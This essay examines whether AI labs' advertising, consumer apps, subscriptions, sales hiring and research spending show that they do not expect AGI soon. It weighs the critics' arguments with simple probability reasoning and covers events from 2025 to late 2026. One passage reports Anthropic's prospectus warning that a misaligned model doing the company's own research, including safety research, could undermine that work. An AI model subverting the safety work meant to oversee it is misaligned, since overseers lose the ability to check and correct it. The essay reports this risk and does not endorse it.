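# The argument that AI labs behave like ordinary software businesses, not AGI-builders

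## The argument and what it would have to show

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For years their leaders have said they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people, and several have said it is close. Meanwhile, the labs sell subscriptions, seek corporate customers, launch consumer apps, run advertisements and hire much as any software company does. Some critics think this conduct casts doubt on those claims. They argue that a company expecting to have AGI within a few years would hardly bother with ads.

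The computer scientist Cal Newport stated the argument plainly in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, written in 2025 just after OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and scrolling through AI-generated videos. Newport wrote that a company that still expected its technology to run large parts of the economy before long "wouldn't be seeking to make a quick buck selling ads" alongside deepfakes.

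The ordinary business that critics have in mind is software as a service (SaaS), in which customers pay a subscription, usually per user per month, for a program that runs on the seller's servers. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, fits that description well. When Newport wrote, its paid tiers included one at $20 a month and one at $200. Labs also sell access through an API, which lets other companies' software use their models, and usually charge by the amount of text processed. Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and probably the industry's most widely quoted critic, has called OpenAI "an extremely boring (and bad!) software business".

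AGI is harder to define. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, traces the term to a 1997 article by the physicist Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. The researchers Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularized the term in the early 2000s. Voss defined AGI as a system that can reliably do any cognitive task that a competent human can. Others have since required it to match the best expert in every field. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work".

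Under OpenAI's definition, AGI is something that does paid work, so a company that sells AI for some paid work today can describe its product as an early, partial version of AGI. Selling software then looks less like a departure from the mission than it would under Gubrud's definition.

### What the labs have said

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", and TIME reported that the company was beginning to focus on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and dislikes the term AGI, has said that "powerful AI" could arrive by 2027. Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, thought AGI might come as soon as 2025 or 2026. Goldman, who collected these forecasts, also found that OpenAI's head of sales had named her team the "AGI Sherpas", so at least one person at OpenAI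 saw no conflict between selling software and expecting AGI.

These forecasts cover different spans of time. In *Ten years*, OpenAI's anniversary post from December 2025, Altman wrote that the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within another decade. A company that believes this may still have to pay for ten years of salaries and chips first, so selling advertising in the meantime is consistent with its forecast. Newport's inference is much stronger against someone who expects AI to take over the economy in eighteen months. Anyone using the argument therefore has to say which forecast the labs' conduct is supposed to contradict.

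### Three conclusions from the same conduct

Critics draw at least three conclusions from the labs' commercial behavior, and readers often run them together:

- The lab does not believe that AGI is near.
- The technology is not close to AGI, whatever the lab believes.
- AI may become very capable, but it will spread slowly through the economy.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A lab can sincerely believe it will build AGI and be wrong. Its managers can privately doubt that AGI is coming, only for their own researchers to build it. And even if a machine met every definition of AGI, hospitals and insurers could still take years to reorganize their work around it.

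Newport concludes that OpenAI spent tens of billions of dollars hoping to build something more important than any other modern invention, "only to finally realize" that the result, though impressive, could not remake the world by itself. The word "realize" goes further than his evidence. A company can only realize something that is true, so Newport is claiming that the technology has this limit, as well as that OpenAI has come to believe it does.

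Zitron thinks the talk of AGI is an insincere story for raising money. In *Put Up Or Shut Up* (2024), he accused OpenAI of deliberately misrepresenting itself as on the path to AGI, and supposed that Altman knew well it would probably never get there. By April 2026 he was describing Altman's remarks on superintelligence as a way to inflate the value of his stock, though he allowed that OpenAI might have started with noble intentions. In June, on the Newcomer Podcast's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he accused Anthropic of a deliberate con too. Most of his case rests on the companies' finances and the unreliability of their products.

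Zitron does sometimes reason from companies' conduct. In *How To Argue With An AI Booster*, he cited an August 2025 report that Meta was considering shrinking its AI division, and remarked that this "sure doesn't seem like something you'd do if you thought AI was the future". He had made a similar inference in a November 2024 talk, arguing that the big technology companies were pushing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow, and calling Meta "kind of a dying company". The engineer Dan Luu checked this claim against the companies' accounts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026, and Google's parent company and Microsoft also grew faster in 2025 than the year before. Companies that were growing well had the same reasons to push AI as companies in trouble would have had.

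Another problem with the fundraising explanation is that people can believe a story they use to raise money. In *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, the journalist Brian Merchant (2024) describes AGI much as Zitron does, as a driver of investment and enterprise sales and a tool for marketing and recruitment. But Merchant also recounts a 2019 event where an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI would make money. Altman replied that the company had no idea, and that it had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said he actually believed it. Merchant sees no reason to doubt that he was being earnest. If so, Altman took the AGI story literally while it was already attracting investors.

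The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has mostly argued that current AI is not close to AGI. He told Lichtenberg (2025), in *'It's almost tragic'*, that OpenAI's GPT-5 "was sold, basically, as AGI, and it just isn't". That is a judgment about what a model can do, and its truth doesn't depend on whether OpenAI operates as a business. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so we can also infer little from this judgment about the models of late 2026.

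The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the view about slow spread. According to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they argue that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold and that AI's effects will depend on long-term diffusion, the gradual adoption of a technology after its invention. They welcome the labs' turn to building products and accuse nobody of bad faith. On their view, there is no hidden belief to expose, and if AGI has no clear boundary, whether a lab "expects AGI soon" has no clear answer either.

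People who take AGI seriously also conflate the conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, where many members expect AGI within years, one reply in the thread *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas?* was about the technology and gave stalling progress as the simplest answer. Another was about OpenAI's beliefs and argued that selling ads did not feel like the behavior of a company that thought it was building an AGI.

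### Reading Altman's words

Marcus did make an inference about belief in August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out to widespread disappointment. In *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, he argued that Altman was retreating. Altman had said that nobody really knew what AGI was, which Marcus took as an implicit admission that it might not be so close. Altman had also apparently acknowledged that AI might be in a bubble. Marcus based his argument mainly on this change in what Altman said, with little reference to prices or products.

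The chronology fits this reading poorly. Altman was already disparaging the term in the month he declared himself confident of building the thing: PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, a report on an interview published on January 5, 2025, quotes him calling AGI "a very sloppy term". Two weeks later, as Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, reported, he was trying to calm online rumors that OpenAI had secretly achieved it. At a conference that June, according to AI Magazine (2025), he said that the question of what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", and in the same talk he praised a "shockingly smooth exponential" of progress. All of this came before GPT-5. (Zitron dates the "confident" remark to June 2025, which makes Altman's reversal look much quicker than it was.)

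The retreat also did not last. Sun (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance*, noted that Altman still expected AI to make breakthroughs in mathematics and science within two years in the same interview where he called AGI "not a super useful term". By July 2026 he was telling a podcast "we are now, like, in the singularity", a remark that Riemer and Peter (2026) dispute in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Marcus is right that the mood changed in August 2025, and Goldman found the same change across much of the industry, but it is much less clear that Altman's expectations changed with it.

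He also had other reasons to be vague. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft at the time would have restricted Microsoft's access to future technology if OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that playing AGI down was a way to avoid regulation. The writer Cory Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, suspects that the companies have a motive to talk AGI up, because fear of superintelligence could help them win permission to stop competing with one another. Either motive may be real. But if talking AGI up and talking it down both count as signs of insincerity, we can't learn much from the talk about what anyone believes, and it makes sense to look at what the companies spend money and effort on. Economists use the phrase "revealed preference" for what people's choices show about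 what they want. The equivalent here is revealed belief, which is what a company's spending and effort suggest it expects.

### How much an advertisement can show

Running ads is evidence that a lab doesn't believe in AGI only to the extent that a lab that believes in AGI would be less likely to run them than one that doesn't.

Imagine 200 labs, of which 100 expect AGI soon ("believers") and 100 do not, so any one lab starts with a 50% chance of being a believer. If 10% of believers and 90% of non-believers run ads, then 10 believers and 90 non-believers run them, and a lab with ads has a 10% chance of being a believer. Newport has this kind of large drop in mind. But if 85% of believers run ads, and still 90% of non-believers, then a lab with ads has an 85 in 175 chance of being a believer, or about 49%, so the ads are almost no evidence of what the lab expects.

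In general, with B for "the lab expects AGI soon":

odds of B after seeing ads = odds of B before × P(ads if B) ÷ P(ads if not B)

The ratio of the last two terms is 1/9 in the first case and about 0.94 in the second. The result also depends on initial confidence in the lab. Someone who was 90% sure that a lab was sincere would drop only to 50%, even on the figures most favorable to the critics.

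The dispute is over how someone who expected superintelligence soon would act, so pointing to the ads again can't settle it. Another LessWrong essay, *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy*, collects arguments of this form, such as "If the Superintelligence were near, Ilya wouldn't have left OpenAI" (a reference to the company's former chief scientist), and argues that the labs' behavior is compatible with imminent superintelligence. It explains the ads as a way to fund superintelligence, which is extremely expensive to build. On this account, investors won't pay for a promise of a hundred miracle drugs but will pay for a share of online shopping revenue, and a lab that has promised them ads has to deliver them.

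If that is right, the believer's probability is close to 0.85. The reply only stops the ads from counting as evidence against the lab's sincerity, and gives no reason to think the lab is sincere.

A critic might count ads, subscriptions and a large sales force as three separate pieces of evidence that a lab doesn't believe AGI is coming soon. If they were independent, and each had the ratio of 1 to 9, together they would lower the probability that the lab believes it from 50% to well under 1%. But they are not independent if one need for cash explains all of them. Once we know that a lab needs revenue, the second and third ways of raising it add very little evidence. Conduct that a need for money would not explain is stronger evidence. Zitron's Meta example is better than the ads in this respect, because a company that expected AGI soon would have an unusually strong reason to keep its AI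 researchers. However, Meta was only reported to be considering the cut.

### From a lab's belief to the arrival of AGI

If the critics establish that a lab does not expect AGI soon, the question remains how much that tells us about when AGI will come.

How much a lab's ads lower the chance of AGI soon depends on how good the lab is at forecasting. Suppose, again for illustration, that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving soon, and that a lab would expect it in 60% of the cases where it is coming soon and 40% of the cases where it is not. Learning that the lab does not expect AGI soon then lowers the chance from 50% to 40%. Seeing ads is weaker evidence, because even on the critics' figures it leaves a 10% chance that the lab does expect AGI soon, so the chance of AGI soon falls only to 42%. If labs were much better forecasters, right 80% of the time whether or not AGI was coming soon, the same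 ads would lower it to 26%.

One reason to favor the higher figure is that people inside a lab see models months before the public does and know which experiments failed. But their public forecasts have been too early. In late 2024, for example, Altman said that AGI might be achieved in 2025. Founders of AGI companies also found the idea convincing enough to start one, and their enthusiasm predates most of the evidence.

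Harsher critics who treat a lab's loss of faith in AGI as evidence about the technology have to trust the judgment of the same executives whose forecasts they dismiss. Zitron, for example, argues that nobody knows how to get to AGI, or even whether it is possible. If he is right, Altman does not know either, and his private doubts would be about as unreliable as his public confidence.

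## Consumer apps, advertising and adult content

Newport was responding to two announcements from the autumn of 2025. On September 30, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos with sound from written descriptions, along with an iPhone app called Sora. The app had a feed much like TikTok's and let people put themselves and their friends in the videos. In October, Altman said that an age-restricted version of ChatGPT might soon offer erotica.

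Newport compared these plans with AI executives' earlier predictions. Altman had likened the release of GPT-5 to the first atomic bomb test, and Amodei had said that AI might soon automate half of white-collar jobs. Newport thought OpenAI could no longer expect anything so dramatic, since Altman was now "betting his company on its ability to sell ads against AI slop" (mass-produced AI content of little value) and pornography.

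OpenAI had not announced any plan to sell ads on Sora. Its launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), described only one plan for making money, which was to let people pay for extra videos when demand exceeded OpenAI's computing power. The following week, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman told the business analyst Ben Thompson that many people were using Sora to make joke videos for three friends, and that there was "no ad model that can support the cost" of that.

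Newport was more accurate about OpenAI as a whole. On January 16, 2026, the company announced a test of ads in ChatGPT for American users on the free and $8-a-month tiers, according to NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). OpenAI promised to label the ads, separate them from ChatGPT's answers and keep them away from sensitive subjects such as mental health.

A commenter in *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas?* said the video creator Hank Green thought OpenAI was preparing to sell ads like a traditional social media company. The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, asked why OpenAI would spend staff time on the app "if you expected AGI within the current Presidency". His version of the argument is better than Newport's because it gives the forecast a deadline, January 2029.

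Zitron compiled a longer list in the week Sora launched. He said OpenAI was entering, or had hinted that it might enter, social media, workplace software, recruitment, advertising, cloud computing, chip design, consumer hardware and web browsers. He thought OpenAI had leaked many of these ideas to push up its valuation, and concluded that the company had no strategy.

Some items on his list are much stronger evidence than others. OpenAI did release a browser that October, called Atlas, with ChatGPT built in. But its finance chief had said the company was not actively looking at cloud computing. And OpenAI was designing the chips for its own use, as one would expect of a company that wants to train much larger models. The length of the list doesn't prove much either. One LessWrong commenter saw Sora and Atlas as parts of an "everything app", which OpenAI would need to justify its valuation.

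Marcus had made a narrower forecast, that OpenAI would make money from its users' data. The ads in ChatGPT partly support this forecast. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Thompson pointed out that people type so much into a chatbot that OpenAI could target ads extraordinarily well. Under the January rules, though, advertisers see only overall performance figures and no data about individual users. Even a lab that was certain of AGI would have the same reason to exploit its users' data if it were short of cash.

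### What Altman expected AGI to be like

Newport's argument depends on how someone who expects AGI would behave, and Altman had described his own expectations six months before Sora. In the March interview, Thompson asked him whether a website with a billion daily users or the most advanced model would be more valuable in five years, and Altman chose the website. He expected AGI to resemble the transistor, which is cheap, used in everything, and gives no single company an edge. He thought most models outside the frontier would become interchangeable, and that lasting advantages would come from popular products, cheap computing and the best research.

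If AGI will be like that, building consumer apps is a sensible way to prepare for it. Altman may be wrong, and the view is convenient for someone who already runs the world's most popular chatbot, but he can't have invented it to excuse Sora. He also doesn't seem to have sought out the consumer business. He told Thompson that he had wanted to run an AGI research lab and had not expected to run "a big consumer Internet company".

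A new transistor seems a much tamer prospect than an atomic bomb. This supports part of what Newport says, since OpenAI's working expectations may well have been more modest than its most dramatic statements. However, they were already modest in March 2025, so Sora does not mark the moment when the company came to this view.

Altman's attitude to advertising changed more. In 2024 he called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". In March 2025 he told Thompson that he would rather charge people a lot of money for an automated software engineer than make "some number of dimes" from ads, though he did not rule them out. By October he was praising Instagram's ads, and three months later OpenAI was preparing to show its own. This is probably better evidence for Newport's argument than Sora is, because a company that expected to sell expensive automated engineers very soon would have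 had less need for ad revenue. But the need for cash explains the change at least as well. NYU Stern links the change to internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026.

### Which replies can be checked

Altman answered the critics on X soon after Sora came out. He wrote that OpenAI mostly needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that it was focused on AGI "with almost all of our research effort". He added that it was also nice to make people smile and to earn some money toward the cost of computing. He concluded that "reality is nuanced when it comes to optimal trajectories for a company". That remark could justify anything OpenAI did, but the rest of his answer and most other defenses of OpenAI are more specific.

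**Consumer revenue pays for compute.** This is true of a product only if it earns more than it costs, or at least attracts investors. Sora did badly on earnings relative to costs. Zitron estimated that each video cost OpenAI more than $5, while Sacra's *Why Sora failed* put a ten-second clip at about $1.30 and the total at $15 million a day. That total looks high, since it implies more than 11 million clips a day from an app with around five million monthly users. OpenAI let people use the app free at first, within limits, and according to Newport a $20 subscription later bought up to 50 low-resolution videos a month. At $1.30 each, a subscriber who made all 50 would cost OpenAI $65.

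Sora nearly brought OpenAI an investor. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI videos and to invest $1 billion in the company, which at Sacra's rate would have covered about 67 days of video generation. The reply that these products fund AGI research is much more convincing for ads in ChatGPT. Hundreds of millions of people were already using the chatbot without paying, and showing an ad beside an answer adds little to the cost of the answer.

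**Usage provides training data.** CivAI argues in *Sora is helpful for AGI* that likes, views and comments would help OpenAI train its model to make better videos, just as feedback from ChatGPT's users helps improve its text. A LessWrong commenter suggested that Sora's users would find cases where the model gets physics wrong. Another thought Atlas would supply examples of AI acting on websites, which is closer to the paid work in OpenAI's definition of AGI. If such data were important to building AGI, we would expect OpenAI to keep collecting it even when the product lost money.

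**Video models help to simulate the world.** OpenAI made this case when it launched Sora 2. Earlier video models distorted reality to match the request, so a missed basketball shot might jump into the hoop. In Sora 2, the ball bounces off the backboard. OpenAI believes systems that can model failure as well as success will be critical for training AI that understands the physical world. This is a good reason to build the video model, but not to build a social network around it. Mowshowitz, who thinks that AGI is possible and that rushing to build it is reckless, was likewise happy for OpenAI to sell a video generator but objected to the endless feed.

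The model's quality also matters to Newport's claim that the technology had turned out less powerful than OpenAI hoped. In *Slop implies capability*, Masley points to a Sora video of a horse riding on skateboards. Nobody programmed the model with rules for how horses move, yet the hooves move as they should. The video is pointless, but a system that can learn this from data can probably learn more useful things too.

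**A lab that expects AGI may still hedge.** One LessWrong commenter, who doubted that OpenAI still had AGI as its single goal, thought ordinary products would let it survive as a normal technology company if AGI took decades. A lab that is 80% sure of AGI within five years has a one-in-five chance of needing another business, so some hedging is prudent. But hedging can explain almost any product. Testing that explanation requires knowing what share of the company's resources goes into the hedge, since a confident lab should hedge less than a doubtful one. Altman's "almost all of our research effort" doesn't give that share, because it leaves out the product staff and the chips that serve customers. It also doesn't fully answer Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had asked about staff time.

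**A large company can do several things at once.** The person who started the LessWrong thread wondered whether OpenAI's main shortage was of top AI researchers. If so, it could hire other people to make apps without slowing research, and the apps would justify computing capacity that researchers could use later. Altman told Thompson in March 2025 that he didn't think OpenAI could succeed "at just doing one thing", and in October he compared its projects to a series of startups inside one company. When Thompson recalled his earlier worries about limited computing capacity, Altman replied that a lot more capacity was coming. The argument that OpenAI can do both fails if the projects compete for the same chips.

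### What happened in 2026

Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but its new downloads fell 32% in December 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Sacra estimates that they had dropped to about a million a month by February. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app shut down on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives September 24 as the end date for the API.

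OpenAI gave growing demand for compute as a reason for discontinuing Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that every frontier lab was short of processing power for both research and commercial work. The week before, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had told employees to pause "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). In an internal note quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is killing its Sora video generator*, she wrote that spreading effort across too many apps "has been slowing us down". OpenAI reportedly planned to combine Atlas, ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in a single app. It also stopped trying to handle purchases inside ChatGPT. Altman had defended that feature to Thompson in October, though he acknowledged that OpenAI might be wrong about it.

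So by Simo's own account, OpenAI could not do all these things at once without trade-offs. The data from Sora's users also cannot have been very valuable to OpenAI, or it would have been slower to give up Sora.

The world-simulation reply held up better. OpenAI said the Sora team would continue this research to advance robotics, as we would expect if the model had mattered more than the app. But *OpenAI Leadership Changes* (Peters) reports that Bill Peebles, who led the team, later left the company, as did OpenAI's vice president of AI for science. People leave for many reasons, but both worked in areas that Altman and OpenAI had cited when they defended Sora.

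In August 2025 an interviewer asked Altman for a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning, and he answered that OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. Two months later he announced a plan to allow erotica, and 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* recalled the exchange. OpenAI had shelved the plan "indefinitely" by the end of March 2026, according to Parekh's *AI*, which cited the Financial Times.

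OpenAI kept testing ads in the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT while it was closing Sora. Axios thought the ads were meant to impress potential investors before a share offering. This is consistent with the funding reply, since OpenAI kept a source of revenue that needed few extra chips and dropped one that needed a great many.

Anthropic campaigned against ads in chatbots. Its leaders talk about powerful AI at least as confidently as Altman does, so a lab can expect AGI soon and still refuse ads. But refusing ads was much easier for Anthropic because it had concentrated on coding tools and had far fewer free users to support. The campaign was also ordinary software marketing, since it told customers that a rival's product has ads.

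### Whether the closure counts against Newport

Newport wrote that it was "somewhat beside the point" whether Sora lasted, because what struck him was that OpenAI had released it at all. Sora's closure doesn't refute him, and he had correctly identified the cost of making videos as the app's main weakness. But if chasing quick consumer revenue is a sign that a company has stopped expecting AGI, then giving up that revenue should be at least a weak sign that it still expects AGI.

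OpenAI's closure of Sora is very weak evidence about whether it is an ordinary software business or an AGI-builder, because either would probably have done the same. The chips went to coding tools and products for business customers, which looked more profitable and where Anthropic was gaining ground. Closing Sora also removed a source of copyright disputes ahead of a possible share offering. Those reasons would have been enough for a company with no thought of AGI. A company that expected AI to take over AI research within a few years would also have moved chips to coding, since AI that writes code is the most direct way to get there.

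OpenAI dropped both of the ventures Newport named while it was finishing initial development of its next family of models, which shows that he exaggerated the stakes. A company does not usually bet its future on a product and then abandon it in less than seven months.

Later in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI wanted to bring Sora back, after xAI and Google had continued with video. It is much more likely that OpenAI changed its product plans in response to chip supply and competitors' moves, and that its expectations about AGI had little to do with it. If the plans had reflected its belief in AGI, OpenAI would have lost faith in the autumn of 2025, regained it in the spring and lost it again later in 2026.

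## Subscriptions, enterprise sales, hiring and spending

When OpenAI closed Sora, it moved Sora's chips to coding tools and business customers, the part of the company that most resembles an ordinary software firm. Zitron described that part in his October 2025 essay, which called OpenAI a boring and bad software business. ChatGPT had 20 million paying subscribers as of April 2025, and OpenAI had 5 million business seats as of August. It had sold 500,000 of those seats to California State University for $2.50 a month each, so a tenth of them brought in only about $15 million a year. OpenAI's total revenue in the first half of 2025 was $4.3 billion.

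Zitron also pointed out that OpenAI earned only a small share of its revenue from its API. He concluded that OpenAI was effectively one more startup selling products built on language models. This doesn't follow, because OpenAI trains its own models, while most of those startups rent theirs. But the small API revenue was evidence that not many companies were rebuilding their operations around OpenAI's models in 2025, since they would probably have been paying a lot for access.

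Businesses have bought much more since then. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported in February that the company had more than 9 million paying business users. Its business revenue grew 32% in July alone, according to an internal memo described in 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. Anthropic depends on business customers even more than OpenAI does, and its chief executive, Amodei, can sound like the head of any other software company. He said "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center" in a December 2025 interview quoted by Fortune (2026).

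### Why charge only $200 a month?

A critic could also point to price. ChatGPT's top individual tier cost $200 a month in 2025, while an office worker costs an employer thousands a month. If OpenAI thought it was close to selling a replacement for that worker, it would seem to be giving away nearly all of the value.

Competition pushes prices toward what a product costs to supply, however much it is worth to the buyer. Suppose an AI that costs $150 a month to run could do the work of an employee who costs $6,000 a month. A lab with no rivals could charge almost $6,000. If a second lab had an equally good model, the two would undercut each other until the price was not far above $150, and the employer would keep most of the savings.

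The labs have close rivals. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) describes an early tester who preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to OpenAI's newest model for coding. It also reports that Google was gaining market share and that Amazon had just released an open model. Some customers already pay much more than $200 when a lab charges by use. A commenter quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) knew people at a former employer who spent thousands of dollars a month this way, and thought far cheaper models could do most of the same work.

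This reply would fail if only one lab had a system that could replace a worker. The $200 price is therefore some evidence that no lab was selling such a system in 2025. It is hardly evidence of what OpenAI expected to have in 2028, because a company has to price the product it has now.

The reply also implies that if competition would keep prices near cost even after AGI arrived, the companies that built it might never earn back what they spent. Someone who uses competition to explain the $200 subscription therefore has more reason to take Zitron's worries about the labs' finances seriously.

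### Salespeople, engineers and Windsurf

OpenAI has built the sales organization of a large software company. In December 2025 it appointed its first chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, then CEO of the workplace chat company Slack. She left after about eight months, and OpenAI replaced her with Dali Rajic, formerly president of the security company Wiz. Rajic made his first major hire, a head of worldwide sales, in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*).

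*OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists ServiceNow's marketing chief and the head of Google Cloud's partner programs among OpenAI's recruits. It also includes the creator of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and a prominent AI researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Together, the hires fit both an ordinary software business and a company trying to build AGI.

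A lab that expects AI to do most office work within a few years can still have reason to hire a sales force. A salesperson can bring in revenue within months, and hiring one commits the lab to very little because it can let that person go in two years.

The labs' use of engineers who work with individual customers is more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched services businesses in 2026, and such businesses usually fit a product to each customer's systems. An AI that could do any job from plain instructions would need much less fitting. Customers' need for this help is evidence that current models can't yet do that, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organizations take a long time to absorb a technology. A lab could accept this and still expect its next few models to need less help.

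Job advertisements do little to settle the argument. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, which tracks OpenAI's listings, counted 749 open roles across 33 teams on August 21, 2026, but did not divide them between sales and research. The ten roles open longest were all technical, including one for a safety researcher that had been open for more than three years.

The pay is more unusual. OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Few software companies pay that much. OpenAI evidently considered these people extremely valuable, which could be because they were building AGI or just because they were very hard to replace in a profitable market.

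OpenAI's attempt to buy Windsurf, whose tool helps programmers write code with AI, would at first seem odd for a company that expected AI to write software by itself. In May 2025 OpenAI entered an exclusive agreement to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, but the exclusivity period expired in July without a sale. Google then licensed Windsurf's technology and hired its founders (Garfinkle, 2025, *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*). OpenAI had earlier approached the maker of Cursor, a competing tool, but the company wasn't interested in selling.

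Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Anthropic securities filing. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. As AI did more of the programming, the tools through which programmers gave it work became more valuable. Cursor's maker was worth $9 billion in mid-2025, and Cursor sold for $60 billion in 2026. This suggests that even a lab that foresaw the 90% figure had good reason to want Windsurf.

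Anthropic may still need engineers despite the 90% figure, and the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. The share of model research and development that Claude leads is more useful. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that this share rose from zero in February to 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising. So a lab can hire people while it automates their work, as long as it still needs them for the rest.

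### Research spending

OpenAI's spending resembles a software company's much less than its pricing does. In the first half of 2025 it spent $6.7 billion on research and development, according to figures from The Information that Zitron cites. That was 156% of its revenue. Salesforce, one of the largest SaaS companies, reported spending about $5.5 billion on research and development in its fiscal year 2025, or roughly a seventh of its $37.9 billion revenue.

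Zitron considers the $6.7 billion spent on research a waste, because it produced GPT-5, which he thought deeply underwhelming, and Sora 2. He may be right about the results, but he can't easily use the spending to show that OpenAI is an ordinary software business, since such a business would have stopped long before its research cost more than its sales.

The spending is weaker evidence that OpenAI expects AGI, because it shows that OpenAI is betting on better models but not how much better it expects them to get. A lab that stops training better models soon loses customers to one that continues. OpenAI experienced a mild version of this in the autumn of 2026, when its revenue stopped growing partly because customers disliked GPT-6.2. Someone who expected software to improve steadily but never become AGI could therefore still approve an enormous research budget.

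### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists industry code 7372, the US category for prepackaged software. In the filing, the company also says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

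In its S-1, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company also warns that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model (one with aims its makers did not intend) could undermine that work. It adds that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

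Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they knew about. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages deal with risks. A lab that privately thought extinction very unlikely might still have included it, so these warnings don't prove sincerity, even though misleading investors is illegal.

The business plan is better evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of the plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Mowshowitz also thinks the company played down the dangers and tried to sound as normal as it could. If that is right, some of the ordinary business language that critics point to was chosen for investors, and the plan to have AI improve AI is closer to what Anthropic believes.

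By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate. They make sense only if Anthropic expects to sell far more AI than it does now, though that could happen without AGI.

Anthropic has been more guarded about timing, although it told investors that drastically faster progress was close, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about AI that can design its own successor, and adds that such AI is not inevitable.

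On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic went public, Amodei announced a delay that is harder to explain as ordinary business. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Software companies often delay products that don't work, but they seldom do so out of concern that the next version might be too capable.

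The delay did little to slow Anthropic, however. Its smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A reputation for caution may also help Anthropic sell to large companies. Still, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, so even a small unilateral delay is some evidence that its leaders take their warnings seriously.

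### The finances in December 2026

OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion. Forlini reports that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, which implies that OpenAI had expected over $60 billion. The $50 billion figure is also partly a forecast. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year.

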